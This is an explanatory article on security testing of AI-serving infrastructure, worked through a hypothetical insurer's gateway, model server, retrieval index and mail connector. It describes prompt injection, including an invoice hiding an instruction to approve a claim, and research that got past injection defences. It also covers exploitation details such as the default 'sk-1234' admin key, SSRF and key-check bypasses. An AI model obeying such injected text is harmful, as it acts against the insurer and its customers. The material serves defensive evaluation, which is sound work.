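# Security evaluation of AI-serving infrastructure

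## How a model request travels through a company's systems

AI-serving infrastructure is the software that carries requests to an AI model and returns the answers. When a company adds an assistant to an existing service, it usually also adds programs that load the model or relay traffic to someone else's, a new store of keys, a searchable copy of company documents, and links to systems such as mail. Security evaluators must establish what each component holds and who can reach it, work out what an attacker could do with that access, and test whether the protections work. Most of this work concerns servers, networks and credentials, though some concerns model behaviour, such as whether a hostile document can steer an answer.

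Much of the software is new. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists model servers such as Ollama and vLLM, platforms for building agents such as Dify, and workflow engines such as ComfyUI. Individuals and small teams with limited security expertise often run these programs, frequently within direct reach of untrusted networks. The usual faults are simple ones, such as a server without a login or a configuration file full of keys that anyone can download. Researchers have mostly studied other problems. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classified 120 studies of language models that companies sell or use as services. It found that 44.2% concentrated on whether the model behaves as its instructions require, and a combined 13.3% on whether customers get the model they pay for, whether the service stays up at a bounded cost, or whether anyone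 can trace what happened. The review included only a sample of the behavioural studies, so the real imbalance is probably larger.

### The insurer's system

A hypothetical insurer's staff handle claims in a web portal that connects to a claims database, a document store of policies and invoices, and a mail system. The company then adds an AI assistant to the portal. The assistant uses a gateway with its own key database, a model server on the company's hardware, an account with an outside provider, and a retrieval index that the company fills from the document store. The gateway can send a question to either the company's model server or the provider.

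These parts communicate through application programming interfaces (APIs). An API is a set of requests that one program accepts from another, and each address that accepts them is an endpoint. The caller has to prove its identity, so the portal holds a credential for each system it calls. It sends the gateway an API key, a long secret string that works for anyone who holds it. It logs in to the claims database with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. It accesses mail with an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another with stated permissions and without the user's password.

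### From the question to the prompt

A claims handler asks the assistant in the company's portal whether a policy covers a roofer's invoice. The portal checks the handler's login, then builds the prompt from the company's standing instructions, the question, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents that seem useful. It stores the conversation and holds credentials for every service it calls. Only the portal has a reliable record of who is asking. Unless it passes that identity on, every later component receives only the portal's own credential.

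The useful documents come from the retrieval index, which holds short passages, each stored with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The index is in effect a second copy of the document store, and even the embeddings are sensitive, since Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that turn them back into text close to the original. The document store checks whether a handler may open a file, but a search index ranks passages by how well they match the question. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that a passage can match well whether or not the handler is allowed to read it. Without a separate check, a passage from a colleague's confidential file can end up in the prompt because it scored highest.

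### Through the gateway

The portal sends the finished prompt to the gateway with a virtual key, a limited key that the gateway issues to one application or team. Suppose the insurer uses LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* sets out what happens next:

1. The gateway looks up the virtual key, first in a fast cache and then in its database, and checks that the key is valid and within budget.
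2. It applies rate limits for the whole server, the key, the user and the team. Some of these count tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write text.
3. A router picks a deployment of the requested model. If the call fails, the router retries within the same group of deployments, and if that fails too it can fall back to another group.
4. The gateway translates the request into the provider's format and makes the call.
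5. Once the answer has gone back, background tasks record the spending and write the logs.

If the insurer's fallback list in step 3 includes the outside provider, a fault in the company's own model server is enough to send claim documents to that provider, and the handler will not notice.

A gateway needs many secrets. Microsoft (2026), drawing on attacks on AI systems that it had investigated, lists provider keys, the admin key (which LiteLLM calls the master key), virtual-key records, database connection strings and routing settings. The admin key matters most because its holder can create other keys. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* gives environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts, as one place to put both the admin key and the database address. Gateways often run in containers, which bundle a program with its files and settings and keep it partly separate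 from the rest of the machine. Operators commonly configure containers through environment variables because it is convenient, but anyone who can run commands inside the gateway's container can usually read all of them. Microsoft advises companies to keep provider keys in a managed secret store instead.

The gateway also handles every prompt and answer in readable form, and logging can copy them to other systems. LiteLLM, for example, can send logs to outside tools such as Langfuse and Datadog. A setting removes the messages from these logs, but an administrator can let holders of certain keys turn it off for a single request.

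### The model server and the provider

On the company's own hardware, the request ends at the model server, which loads the model's files into memory and generates the answer. The server holds those files permanently and holds the text of each request while processing it.

Like most servers, a model server has an ordinary interface for applications and an administrative interface through which operators change how the server runs. The two can share a web server, as they do in vLLM, a widely used model server. One vLLM endpoint answers chat requests, while others pause generation or replace the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. vLLM's *Security* page warns that the server's API key setting does not protect these controls, and advises operators to put a filtering proxy in front of the server.

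If a request includes a link to an image, vLLM may download the image itself, and LiteLLM does so when the chosen provider does not accept links. An attacker can instead supply an address that only the server can reach, such as the internal service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Making a server fetch an address chosen by an attacker is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). As a defence, vLLM offers a list of permitted domains and a setting that prevents redirects from bypassing the list.

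If the gateway routes the request to the outside provider, it attaches the provider's key and sends the prompt over an encrypted connection. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but the provider has to read it to answer it, so the policy wording, the invoice and the customer's name routinely reach another company without any attack. The provider returns an answer and a bill, and the insurer has little means of its own to confirm which model produced the answer or whether the token count behind the bill is right.

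### Connectors and the return trip

Sometimes the model's output is a request for more information. The model can only produce text, so to read a mailbox, for example, it names a tool and the inputs to give it. The application runs that tool through a connector, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. One question from the handler may therefore lead to several requests through the gateway, each with a longer prompt than the last.

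Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for an AI application to find and call tools. An MCP server lists each tool with its name, a plain-language description and the inputs it expects. Yang and colleagues note that the model treats the description as trusted text, so whoever writes it can influence what the model does. The code that runs the tool can also have the same kinds of bugs as other software.

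The connector holds the credential for the system it opens, and the handler's identity is often lost at this step. Agents commonly call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's, according to Arceo and Narsing. Suppose the insurer's mail connector holds a token for every mailbox in the claims department. A junior handler's question can then draw on a manager's mail, because the connector's reach (the systems and data someone could get to through it) is wider than the handler's. Stored conversations can also show handlers data they are no longer allowed to see. A handler who loses access to a claim on Tuesday may still have passages retrieved on Monday in the chat, unless the system checks permissions again at each turn.

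### Flaws and their scores

Remote code execution, the most serious common flaw in server software, lets someone on the network run their own program on the server. An intruder who did this on the insurer's gateway could obtain the admin key and the provider's key.

Publicly known flaws get a CVE number, a catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. CVE-2026-42271, for example, is a command-execution flaw in LiteLLM that, on its own, only callers with valid credentials can exploit. Most catalogue entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In the current version, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that the score does not measure risk. The database rates the flaw without considering any particular company's circumstances.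 A flaw scored 9.8 on a test machine that nothing can reach may matter less to the insurer than one scored 6.5 on its gateway. A flaw can also score 10 because the vendor withheld the details, in which case the database's analysts assume the worst.

An evaluator who filters a list of flaws for "high and above" can miss entries that nobody has scored yet. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, stopped analysing every new entry on 15 April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). It now prioritises flaws that meet set criteria, and no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that registered the flaw has supplied one.

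### What is ordinary here and what differs

Most of the checks would be familiar to anyone who has tested a web service. They cover logins, patches, network exposure, excessive permissions, and secrets stored in the wrong place. Guidance such as NIST's *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* applies to a gateway as it does to any other API.

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in the material it processes. This is harder to prevent than SQL injection, a classic web flaw in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A model, however, receives everything as one sequence of tokens. If the roofer's invoice contains a hidden instruction to approve the claim, it arrives in the same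 channel as the insurer's own instructions, and the model may follow it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C grants that training and clear marking of outside text can make such attacks harder. He doubts that anyone will ever prevent them completely, and wants designers to limit what the system can do once the model has been fooled. Assuming that some attacks will succeed seems safer for an evaluator, because it shifts attention to the connector's permissions, which someone can test and fix.

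Cloud customers often share hardware, but customers of a model provider also share a single running program. To save money, the provider's model server processes requests from many customers together and stores some of its computation for the beginnings of recent prompts. The server starts responding sooner to a new prompt that begins the same way, so one customer can get clues about what another sent by measuring response times. Only the insurer's own departments share its model server, so such a leak would be less serious there, but it would still matter.

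Finally, because model use is billed by volume, a stolen key is directly worth money. The thief can run model calls on the owner's account, which *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) calls by its industry name, LLMjacking. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) treats this as a separate class of abuse from attempts to make a model misbehave. An attacker may also be able to run up the owner's bill without a key. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, researchers planted decoy puzzles in documents that a model would retrieve. The model's answers stayed the same, but it ran up to 46 times slower on one test set and used far more tokens, which the application's owner pays for.

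### Who controls which component

How much of a request's path a company can inspect depends on how it gets its model. With a public API, the provider runs everything behind the endpoint. In a private deployment, which is common in finance, healthcare and government, the model runs in an environment that the company controls or audits. An intermediary, such as a router or reseller, passes requests from the company to the provider.

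| | Public API | Private deployment | Through an intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application, retrieval index, connectors | Company | Company | Company |
| Model server and hardware | Provider | Company, or a host it audits | Upstream provider |
| Final choice of model and fallback | Company, from the provider's list | Company | Intermediary |
| Outsiders who can read prompts | Provider | None, if the company runs the hardware | Intermediary and provider |
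| Record of use for billing | Provider | Company or host | Intermediary |

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) explains that encryption from the customer usually ends at the intermediary's servers. The intermediary's operator can therefore read prompts, tool calls, credentials and answers. The same operator picks the provider and the model, and writes the log meant to justify the charge. The insurer's own gateway does much the same work with much the same access, but its operators are the insurer's employees.

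A private deployment keeps prompts within the company's own systems, but the company must do its own patching and secure the administrative interface. With a public API, the provider does that work and the company relies on the provider's promises. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed, customers and application developers could deploy 20 on their own. The other 30, including every cryptographic or hardware method of keeping prompts from the provider, needed the provider's cooperation. The insurer uses both a private deployment and a public API, and a line in the gateway's routing settings determines which one a given claim goes through.

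## Setting the scope and mapping what the AI feature adds

An evaluator testing the insurer's assistant can easily end up testing computers the insurer does not own, because a single fallback rule in the gateway can send a request to the provider. The evaluator therefore starts by mapping the system to see whose permission is needed, and obtains it before testing. The map also helps the evaluator choose tests. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), the same attack technique can appear at several points in a system, and its feasibility and harm depend on where the trust boundaries, data flows and delegated authority lie. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties that should not fully trust each other.

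In practice the two tasks overlap. The evaluator can draw a first map by interviewing the insurer's teams and reading their configuration files, then use it to write to the owners before sending any test traffic.

### Permission from every owner

The planning advice in NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* still applies, although the guide long predates AI-serving software. Every assessment should have a written plan that covers the scope, who may test, the practical arrangements, how testers will handle sensitive data, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The plan lists the systems testers may touch, those they must leave alone, and any banned activities. If another organisation owns part of the network or shares a system, it usually has to agree in writing too. NIST also recommends involving lawyers in any penetration test, in which testers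 carry out real attacks.

At the insurer, the teams responsible for the portal, claims database, document store, mail, gateway and model server should all sign. The mail team is easy to forget because the claims department owns the assistant, and the mail connector is a small part of the assistant.

Outside companies publish their own rules, which can differ between services of the same company. Since June 2017, Microsoft has let customers test resources they own on Azure, its cloud service, without advance approval if they follow its rules of engagement. Those rules also cover its AI services. Microsoft encourages testers to try to get past the restrictions in a system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives a model), but only within their own tenant, the part of the service that belongs to them. It forbids denial-of-service tests, the extraction of model weights or other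 customers' documents, and the use of anyone else's credentials, even those already leaked publicly.

Microsoft's testers must also stop once they have initial proof that a flaw exists. An ordinary penetration test goes further. NIST wants testers to use each foothold to look for the next and learn how far an intruder would get. The insurer's evaluator will usually have to work that out for the provider's side of the connection by analysis rather than further testing.

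Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers test their own infrastructure without prior approval, but only on listed services, according to its *Vulnerability Reporting*. Its contact-centre service is not on the list. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* rules out customer penetration tests and requires written approval at least two weeks before a load test. Even with approval, the customer is responsible for any damage.

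Even a mild test can breach the contract with a model provider. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbade customers to circumvent rate limits or bypass protective measures, which an evaluator might do by checking whether a limit holds. The evaluator should read the version that applies to the insurer and ask the provider in writing about anything unclear. An evaluator who uses a model as a testing tool should also check that model's terms. Anthropic, for example, allows security testing on systems that the user owns or has the owner's authorisation to test, though users may have to apply for adjusted access if the work falls under its real-time cyber safeguards.

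All of this applies to testers the insurer has hired. If the insurer also wants independent researchers to report flaws, it can adopt the standard statement that HackerOne (2026) published in January, which gives authorisation and legal protection for good-faith testing of AI systems.

The plan should also specify where each test will run. For tests that could interrupt service or expose real records, NIST suggests using a separate copy of the system filled with invented personal data. It warns that copies rarely match the original, so testers can miss flaws. With an AI feature, the copy is likely to differ in its fallback list, connector permissions and index contents, and the evaluator can check most of these against the production settings. Each tester should have a separate account, and the plan should include the addresses of the test machines so that administrators can tell a test from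 an attack. Testers who find a real intruder should stop work on the affected systems and report the intrusion. Microsoft requires testers who accidentally access someone else's data to stop, notify the company, delete the data and mention the access in their report, which is a reasonable default elsewhere.

### Finding every component

The insurer's inventory will miss any gateway that a team set up for an experiment and never registered, but other records can reveal it. Network logs show which machines contact model providers, and invoices and expense claims show who pays them. Searching code and settings files for provider keys also finds programs that call a provider directly, without a gateway. An outsider could use a settings file left readable on a web server to start mapping the same systems.

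Ordinary vulnerability scanners are less useful here because many have no entry for AI components, so they find an open port without identifying the service behind it. The scanner that Yang and colleagues built at Tencent identifies more than 75 such components from their responses. Scanners designed for ordinary version numbers can also misjudge whether a known flaw applies to an AI component. The model server llama.cpp, for example, labels its releases with build numbers such as b7824, and other projects use a "latest" tag that points to a different version after each release. The evaluator should record the exact build that is running, whatever the tag.

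Some components are installed as dependencies of others. LiteLLM can run as a separate gateway or as a library within another program, and a developer who installs an agent framework may get it without choosing it. The evaluator therefore needs a full list of the packages in each running container, including indirect dependencies. A compromised gateway library can put hostile code in the path of every request, and attackers have already tampered with the LiteLLM package.

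### The insurer's map, before and after

Before the AI feature, the insurer had to consider four interfaces: the portal, the claims database, the document store and the mail system. Three data paths, each with its own credential, connected the portal to the other systems. The mail path carried only outgoing letters.

The new feature adds five interfaces: two on the gateway, for requests and administration, and one each on the key database, the model server and the retrieval index. The count excludes the provider's interface because the provider owns it. The feature also adds seven data paths and nine credentials. The table shows the main direction in which sensitive data flows along each path.

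| Data path | Credential | Held by | Data it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims database to portal | Service account | Portal | Customer and claim records |
| Document store to portal | Service account | Portal | Policies and invoices |
| Portal to mail system | Token that can only send | Portal | Letters to customers |
| **New:** portal to gateway | Virtual key | Portal | Prompts and answers |
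| **New:** gateway to model server | Model server's API key | Gateway | Prompts and answers |
| **New:** gateway to provider | Provider's API key | Gateway | Prompts and answers, outside the company |
| **New:** gateway to key database | Database password | Gateway | Virtual-key records and budgets |
| **New:** document store to index | Indexer's reading account and its writing account | Indexer | Every document that the indexer copies |
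| **New:** index to portal | Search key | Portal | Passages from any indexed document |
| **New:** mailbox to portal | OAuth token that can read | Portal's mail connector | The claims department's mail |
| **New:** none (gateway administration) | Admin key | Gateway and its administrators | Control over other keys |

The indexer is the program that copies documents into the index. It needs two credentials for one path because it reads from one system and writes to another. The admin key has no regular data path because administrators use it only occasionally.

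The AI feature increases interfaces from 4 to 9, data paths from 3 to 10 and credentials from 3 to 12, although a claims handler sees only a new chat box. The totals depend somewhat on how the evaluator counts. Counting the model server's administrative controls separately would make 10 interfaces, and giving each department its own virtual key would add credentials. The rows marked as new list items that no earlier security review can have covered, but the totals do not measure risk.

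The comparison also shows changes to existing systems. The claims database has the same single connection as before. The document store has a second reader, which copies files instead of fetching them one at a time. Mail changes the most, because the portal previously only sent it and can now read what outsiders write to the claims department.

### Computing the reach of each credential

The map shows what each credential opens directly. To find its full reach, the evaluator follows the connections onward:

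1. Write down the starting credential and the part of the network from which an attacker would use it.
2. List the interfaces that would accept it from there.
3. For each interface, list what the holder could read, change or set in motion.
4. If the holder could read or create another credential, add that credential to the list and return to step 2.
5. Stop when a round adds nothing new.

When an attacker has taken over a component, the evaluator lists every credential stored in it, then the data that passes through it.

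The portal's virtual key needs only one round. Its holder can send prompts to the company's model server or the provider until the key's budget runs out, but cannot search the document store. The admin key needs a second round because its holder can create new virtual keys and so get around the budget. If the administrative interface also allows changes to routing, the holder might be able to send later prompts, including any policy documents and mail in them, to their own server.

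The mail-reading token opens only one department's mailboxes and cannot send anything, but step 4 can still lead to systems that are not on the map. Many systems reset passwords by email, so someone who can read a handler's mail can request a reset elsewhere, open the message and take over that account.

The index's search key also gives access to passages from every indexed file, including confidential ones, unless the index or the portal repeats the document store's permission check.

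Taking over a whole component gives an intruder more access. An intruder in the portal now obtains six credentials, up from three before the AI feature. Together they open the document store, the claims database, the mail system in both directions, the index and the gateway's request interface. An intruder in the gateway obtains the admin key, the provider's key, the model server's key and the database password. None of these opens the claims database or the mailboxes, but the intruder can still read whatever the assistant retrieves from them, because every prompt passes through the gateway in readable form. The portal and the gateway together give access to all nine interfaces, so they are worth testing early.

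The evaluator should also run the procedure with no credential, once from the internet and once from the office network. Some interfaces accept anyone who can connect, and vLLM's API key does not protect its administrative controls. Each result is a prediction that needs testing, because firewalls, expiry dates and spending limits can make the real reach smaller than the map shows, and forgotten connections can make it larger.

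### Placing the connections on a service model

A scope based only on credentials would miss people such as a roofer who emails an invoice. The roofer has no credentials, but the text of that email can end up in a prompt. Zhou and colleagues provide a way to include such people by dividing a model service into five layers: the supply of models and training data, the running model server, the interface that checks and bills callers, the assembly of the prompt, and the output, which includes actions taken through tools. When the insurer serves requests on its own hardware, it must itself protect the model server and the interface.

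Between the parties are five trust boundaries, which six classes of adversary can cross. The insurer's connections fit them as follows:

| Trust boundary | The insurer's connections | Main adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Between client and interface | Portal to gateway; gateway to model server; gateway to provider | Someone who can only send queries; a customer who uploads training data |
| Between customers of a shared model server | Gateway to provider; gateway to model server, if departments share it | Someone who observes response times |
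| Inside the prompt | Document store to index; index to portal; mailbox to portal | Someone who controls content that the model reads |
| Between customer and provider | Gateway to provider | The provider or an intermediary |
| Supply chain | No live path, but every model file and library | Someone who controls training data, model files or the software that loads them |

A class describes a position, so one person can belong to several. For example, a claims handler can send queries and also upload documents that later appear in other handlers' prompts. The insurer can leave out the class of customers who upload training data, because it does not customise the provider's model. The connection to the provider involves three boundaries, and testing only its login leaves two of them unexamined.

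Some parts of the insurer's map have no obvious place in the table. The three older data paths fall under ordinary application security, and the key database and the gateway's administrative interface mostly do too. Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave out general cloud security, so an evaluator who used only their model could miss the admin key. Listing only credentials could miss the roofer.

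### Why nothing enforces the boundary inside the prompt

At most boundaries, a program can block input. For example, the gateway looks up a virtual key and rejects an invalid one before any model runs. Zhou and colleagues divide a prompt's contents into three levels of privilege: the developer's instructions, then the user's input, then third-party material such as retrieved documents and tool results. But current models have no equivalent check between these levels.

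All three are part of the same sequence of tokens, as are any labels an application adds to mark an email as untrusted. The same computation that processes the email also determines how the model responds to it, with no separate program deciding which sentences the model may treat as instructions. Training helps, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until some version works. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies that got past every defence they tested. The first had success rates above 50% against each of eight injection defences. The second tested twelve defences against injection and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, and had success rates above 90% against most of them. The original evaluations of most of those twelve had reported rates near zero.

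Developers can enforce the boundary outside the model instead. In CaMeL, one of the designs that Zhou and colleagues assess, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but cannot choose tools, so malicious instructions in an invoice cannot add a step to the program. The invoice could still supply a false amount. The design also cannot handle tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says, such as "Read this email and do what it asks", which some of the insurer's staff will probably want.

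In the map, the evaluator should therefore treat anyone who can put text into a prompt as able to attempt whatever the assistant's tools allow. At the insurer, that includes anyone who knows a claims handler's email address.

### How much evidence there is for each goal

Zhou and colleagues also define six security goals and count how many of their 120 studies address each one. Some studies address more than one.

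| Goal | What it requires | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | Weights and system prompts stay private | 25 |
| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, answers and training data stay private | 46 |
| Behavioural integrity | The model follows its policy and the right instructions | 53 |
| Service integrity | The customer gets the model and the bill agreed, and model files run no hidden code | 7 |
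| Availability and cost | The service stays responsive and costs stay bounded under attack | 5 |
| Accountability and provenance | Someone can trace outputs and audit behaviour | 5 |

A service has integrity if, for every request x, it satisfies D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε and c(x) = π(τ(x)). M(x) is the probability distribution over answers from the contracted model, and S(x) is the distribution from the model that actually responds. D measures the distance between the two distributions, and ε is a small allowance for harmless differences in hardware and software. The charge c must equal the published price π for the number of tokens τ that the service actually used. A customer cannot check the first condition from a single answer, because a cheaper model could have given the same one, and cannot check the second if the provider bills for hidden reasoning tokens.

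The last three goals together account for 16 studies (13.3%), less than a third of the number on behavioural integrity. None of the 50 defences addresses availability and cost, and none of the standards and laws compared requires that customers be able to verify the model or the token count.

The researchers searched four databases for work up to June 2026. They found 2,316 records, read 268 in full and kept 91, then added 29 by following citations and running targeted searches. The final 120 comprised 52 attacks, 18 measurement studies and benchmarks, and 50 defences. One author classified them all, and a second independently classified 30. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 and was lowest on whether a defence had been tested against attackers who adapted to it.

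Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 (64.3%) included a production service, meaning one that real customers use. Only 15 of the 50 defences (30.0%) did. That gap is less serious for the insurer than it looks, because the paper's table of defences shows that 12 of the 20 that a customer can install alone (60%) had a production test. Only 3 of the 30 that need the provider's cooperation had one, probably in part because outside researchers cannot install anything on a provider's servers. Testing against adaptive attackers was weaker. Of 20 defences meant to protect model behaviour, 5 had a full test against such attackers, 7 a partial one and 8 none.

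Zhou and colleagues caution that their percentages describe only this collection. Their search terms and choice of journals and conferences shaped it, and it covers recent work less completely because new papers have few citations to follow. The low counts for cost attacks and for leaks between customers are therefore minimums. The count of behavioural studies, which they only sampled, is also a minimum, so a fuller count would probably still show the imbalance, though the exact figures might change. A lack of papers doesn't prove a lack of protection, since gateways such as LiteLLM already enforce budgets that no study in the collection tested.

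The insurer's evaluator can borrow published attacks and benchmarks for prompt injection. Zhou and colleagues found no public benchmark for cost attacks, leaks between customers or model substitution, and they found five studies of supply-chain attackers but no defence. For these threats, the evaluator has to set a limit in advance, such as the most that one question may cost, and measure the insurer's own system against it. Only seven studies cover more than one layer, and none tests how defences at different layers work together. So even if the index filters passages correctly and the gateway removes customer names in separate tests, the evaluator still needs to send a marked test document through the whole path, from the document store to the provider, and check what arrives.

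## Testing which endpoints can be reached and who may use them

The first live tests check the insurer's map of which interfaces an outsider, an employee or an intruder could use. The evaluator connects to each interface from several places and tries several kinds of key. These tests are repetitive and require little knowledge of AI, but the faults they find tend to be urgent because strangers on the internet run similar checks automatically.

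### Why AI software is often open to anyone

Much AI-serving software is designed for a trusted network, which the operator has to provide. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) therefore regard exposure as a predictable result of the software's design as well as of carelessness. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. To share it with colleagues, an operator follows the documented multi-user setup and sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every network the machine belongs to. Ollama doesn't require a key by default, so if one of those networks is the internet, anyone can use the models. Ray, which spreads computing work across many machines, has a control dashboard with no login, and its documentation assumes the machines are behind a firewall. In a campaign known as ShadowRay, attackers exploited Ray clusters that had no firewall.

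LiteLLM can check keys, but its setup guide contains an example admin key, sk-1234, which some operators never replace. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), the admin key also switches authentication on. Before version 1.82.0-stable, a gateway that started without an admin key treated every caller as an administrator. Under the project's security policy, setup mistakes such as a missing admin key are not vulnerabilities. A scanner that only compares version numbers with a list of known flaws can therefore pass a fully updated gateway that still accepts sk-1234, so testers have to try the key itself.

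### Scanning from three places

The evaluator scans first from the internet, then from the office network, then from a container beside the gateway. The office scan shows what an employee, or malware on an employee's laptop, could reach. The container scan shows what an intruder could reach after taking over one small program. A firewall at the network's edge usually doesn't filter traffic between machines inside the network, so the container scan often reaches the most endpoints.

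For the internet scan, the evaluator needs a list of the insurer's public addresses, including those it rents from cloud companies. Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and stores each machine's responses, can suggest addresses that the insurer has forgotten. Its records can be out of date, and cloud companies reassign addresses, so an evaluator who doesn't confirm who holds an address now may attack someone else's machine.

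AI programs have default ports, the numbered channels on which a machine accepts connections. Ollama uses port 11434, LiteLLM uses 4000, and the search database Qdrant uses 6333. Internet-wide scanners check these ports first, but the evaluator should try every port on the insurer's machines, because a team may have moved a service to another port or run two copies.

The evaluator should scan for reachable endpoints and not rely only on the firewall's settings. Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that container software edits the host machine's firewall directly, and that higher-level firewall settings do not intercept traffic the container software has already permitted. By default, a container can open connections to any outside address. The evaluator should also test outward connections from the gateway's container, because the gateway needs to reach only a few known addresses.

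They also found that ordinary container networking can hide callers' addresses. To the program inside the container, every connection then appears to come from the same internal address, with no error. Administrators may therefore be unable to find the evaluator's test machines in the gateway's log. A gateway rule that admits only certain addresses would also fail, because it could not tell callers apart.

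### Identifying the software

Once a port answers, the evaluator identifies the service behind it. Automated scanners send a few harmless requests and compare the replies with stored signatures. Ollama, for instance, returns its version number at one address and a list of its models at another. The scanner by Yang and colleagues then applies more than 1,400 vulnerability rules and labels its findings as verified, version-based or inferred. A version-based finding may be wrong if the operator has applied a fix without changing the version number, so the evaluator should treat version-based and inferred findings as leads to follow up.

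A status code of 401 or 403 normally means the server refused the caller. A 404 means nothing exists at that address, or the server is hiding it. A 200 means success, but a server can return it for a public welcome page while refusing everything else, so the evaluator should record the reply's content as well as its code.

### Trying each route with each kind of key

A gateway or model server has many routes, or endpoints. One may check keys properly while the next does not, so the evaluator repeats the following steps on each:

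1. Send a harmless request, such as a request for the list of models, with no key.
2. Repeat it with the example key from the software's documentation, then with a made-up string.
3. Repeat it with an expired key and with a key that an administrator revoked a minute earlier. LiteLLM's key cache might keep a revoked key working for a while.
4. Repeat it with another team's valid key. The gateway should recognise the key but refuse access to the first team's models, logs and budget.
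5. Try the administrative routes separately, using ordinary keys. Requests that would change something belong on the test copy.
6. Check whether the service also answers over unencrypted HTTP, where anyone along the path can copy the key.
7. Create a test key with a budget of one dollar and send requests until the gateway refuses. Because LiteLLM records spending after it has answered, the evaluator should also send many requests at once and measure how far the total goes over.

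The made-up string in step 2 would have exposed a serious flaw in LiteLLM, which checks keys on its MCP route with separate code. Shriki found that this code let in any caller who presented any string, even a single letter. It was supposed to pass unrecognised keys on to outside services as possible OAuth tokens, but it treated the caller as logged in. A tester who tried only the chat route would have missed the flaw, because that route correctly refused the made-up string. Shriki's company, the cloud security firm Wiz, confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public gateways. Attackers have used it, and the developers have since fixed it.

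Step 5 needs ordinary keys because an administrative route can check who the caller is without checking what the caller may do. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes such a case, CVE-2026-35029, in which an account meant only to read LiteLLM's settings could also change them.

Suppose the insurer's evaluator gets these results:

| Interface | Reached from | Wrongly accepted | Encrypted | Spending limit |
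|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, requests | Office, container | A revoked key, for one minute | Yes | $50 a day per key; worked |
| Gateway, administration | Office, container | Another team's key, to read settings | Yes | Not applicable |
| Model server, chat | Container | Nothing | No | None |
| Model server, administrative controls | Container | Any caller without a key | No | Not applicable |
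| Key database | Container | Nothing | No | Not applicable |
| Retrieval index | Office, container | Any caller without a key | Yes | Not applicable |
| Ollama server, not on the map | Internet, office | Any caller without a key | No | None |
| Provider account | Internet, as intended | Not tested | Yes | None set |

The Ollama server belongs to an analyst who followed the multi-user instructions and left the company in spring. It holds no claims data, but anyone on the internet can use it, so the insurer should take it offline the same day. The retrieval index is less exposed but probably more damaging, since any employee can search passages from every document in it. The insurer can fix the model server's administrative controls with the filtering proxy that vLLM recommends. The evaluator did not try wrong keys on the provider's service because the insurer does not own it, but found from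 the account's settings that the account had no spending limit.

### What the exposure surveys counted

Published surveys give some idea of how common these results are, although they measure different things. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covers 320,102 public services across 15 frameworks for running models and building applications on them. Over 40% used unencrypted HTTP. More than 210,000, about two-thirds, had missing or generic metadata for TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses. This metadata helps a caller confirm which server has answered. Anyone could reach the services in the total, but many refused requests, so fewer were open for anyone to use. The count also dates from May 2025, a long time ago for software this new.

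Wiz ran a narrower test in February 2026, trying the example admin key on 3,074 LiteLLM gateways found through Shodan. The key worked on 294 of them, or 9.6%. Operators had set no key on 191 of those, so any string would have worked, and the other 103 still had the example value. This is good evidence because the researchers observed the fault directly instead of inferring it from a version number. But it was a single scan of one product, and Wiz did not publish the result until September.

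A count from Mysterium VPN, a company that sells virtual private networks, looks much worse. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company's researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. The company has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and the measure could mislead, because a server might show its front page to everyone but still require a key to run a model. The other 98% would therefore not necessarily have answered a stranger's prompt. Similarly, the gateways outside Wiz's 9.6% were not necessarily safe.

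Decoys, or honeypots, distort such counts further. These are fake servers that researchers or security companies put online to record what attackers do, and they often imitate badly configured servers and accept weak keys on purpose. When Wiz searched again in August, it found more than 85,000 apparent LiteLLM gateways, nearly 28 times as many as in February, and concluded that most were decoys or test systems. If Wiz had tried the example key on all of them, the failure rate could have risen sharply without any real company becoming more careless.

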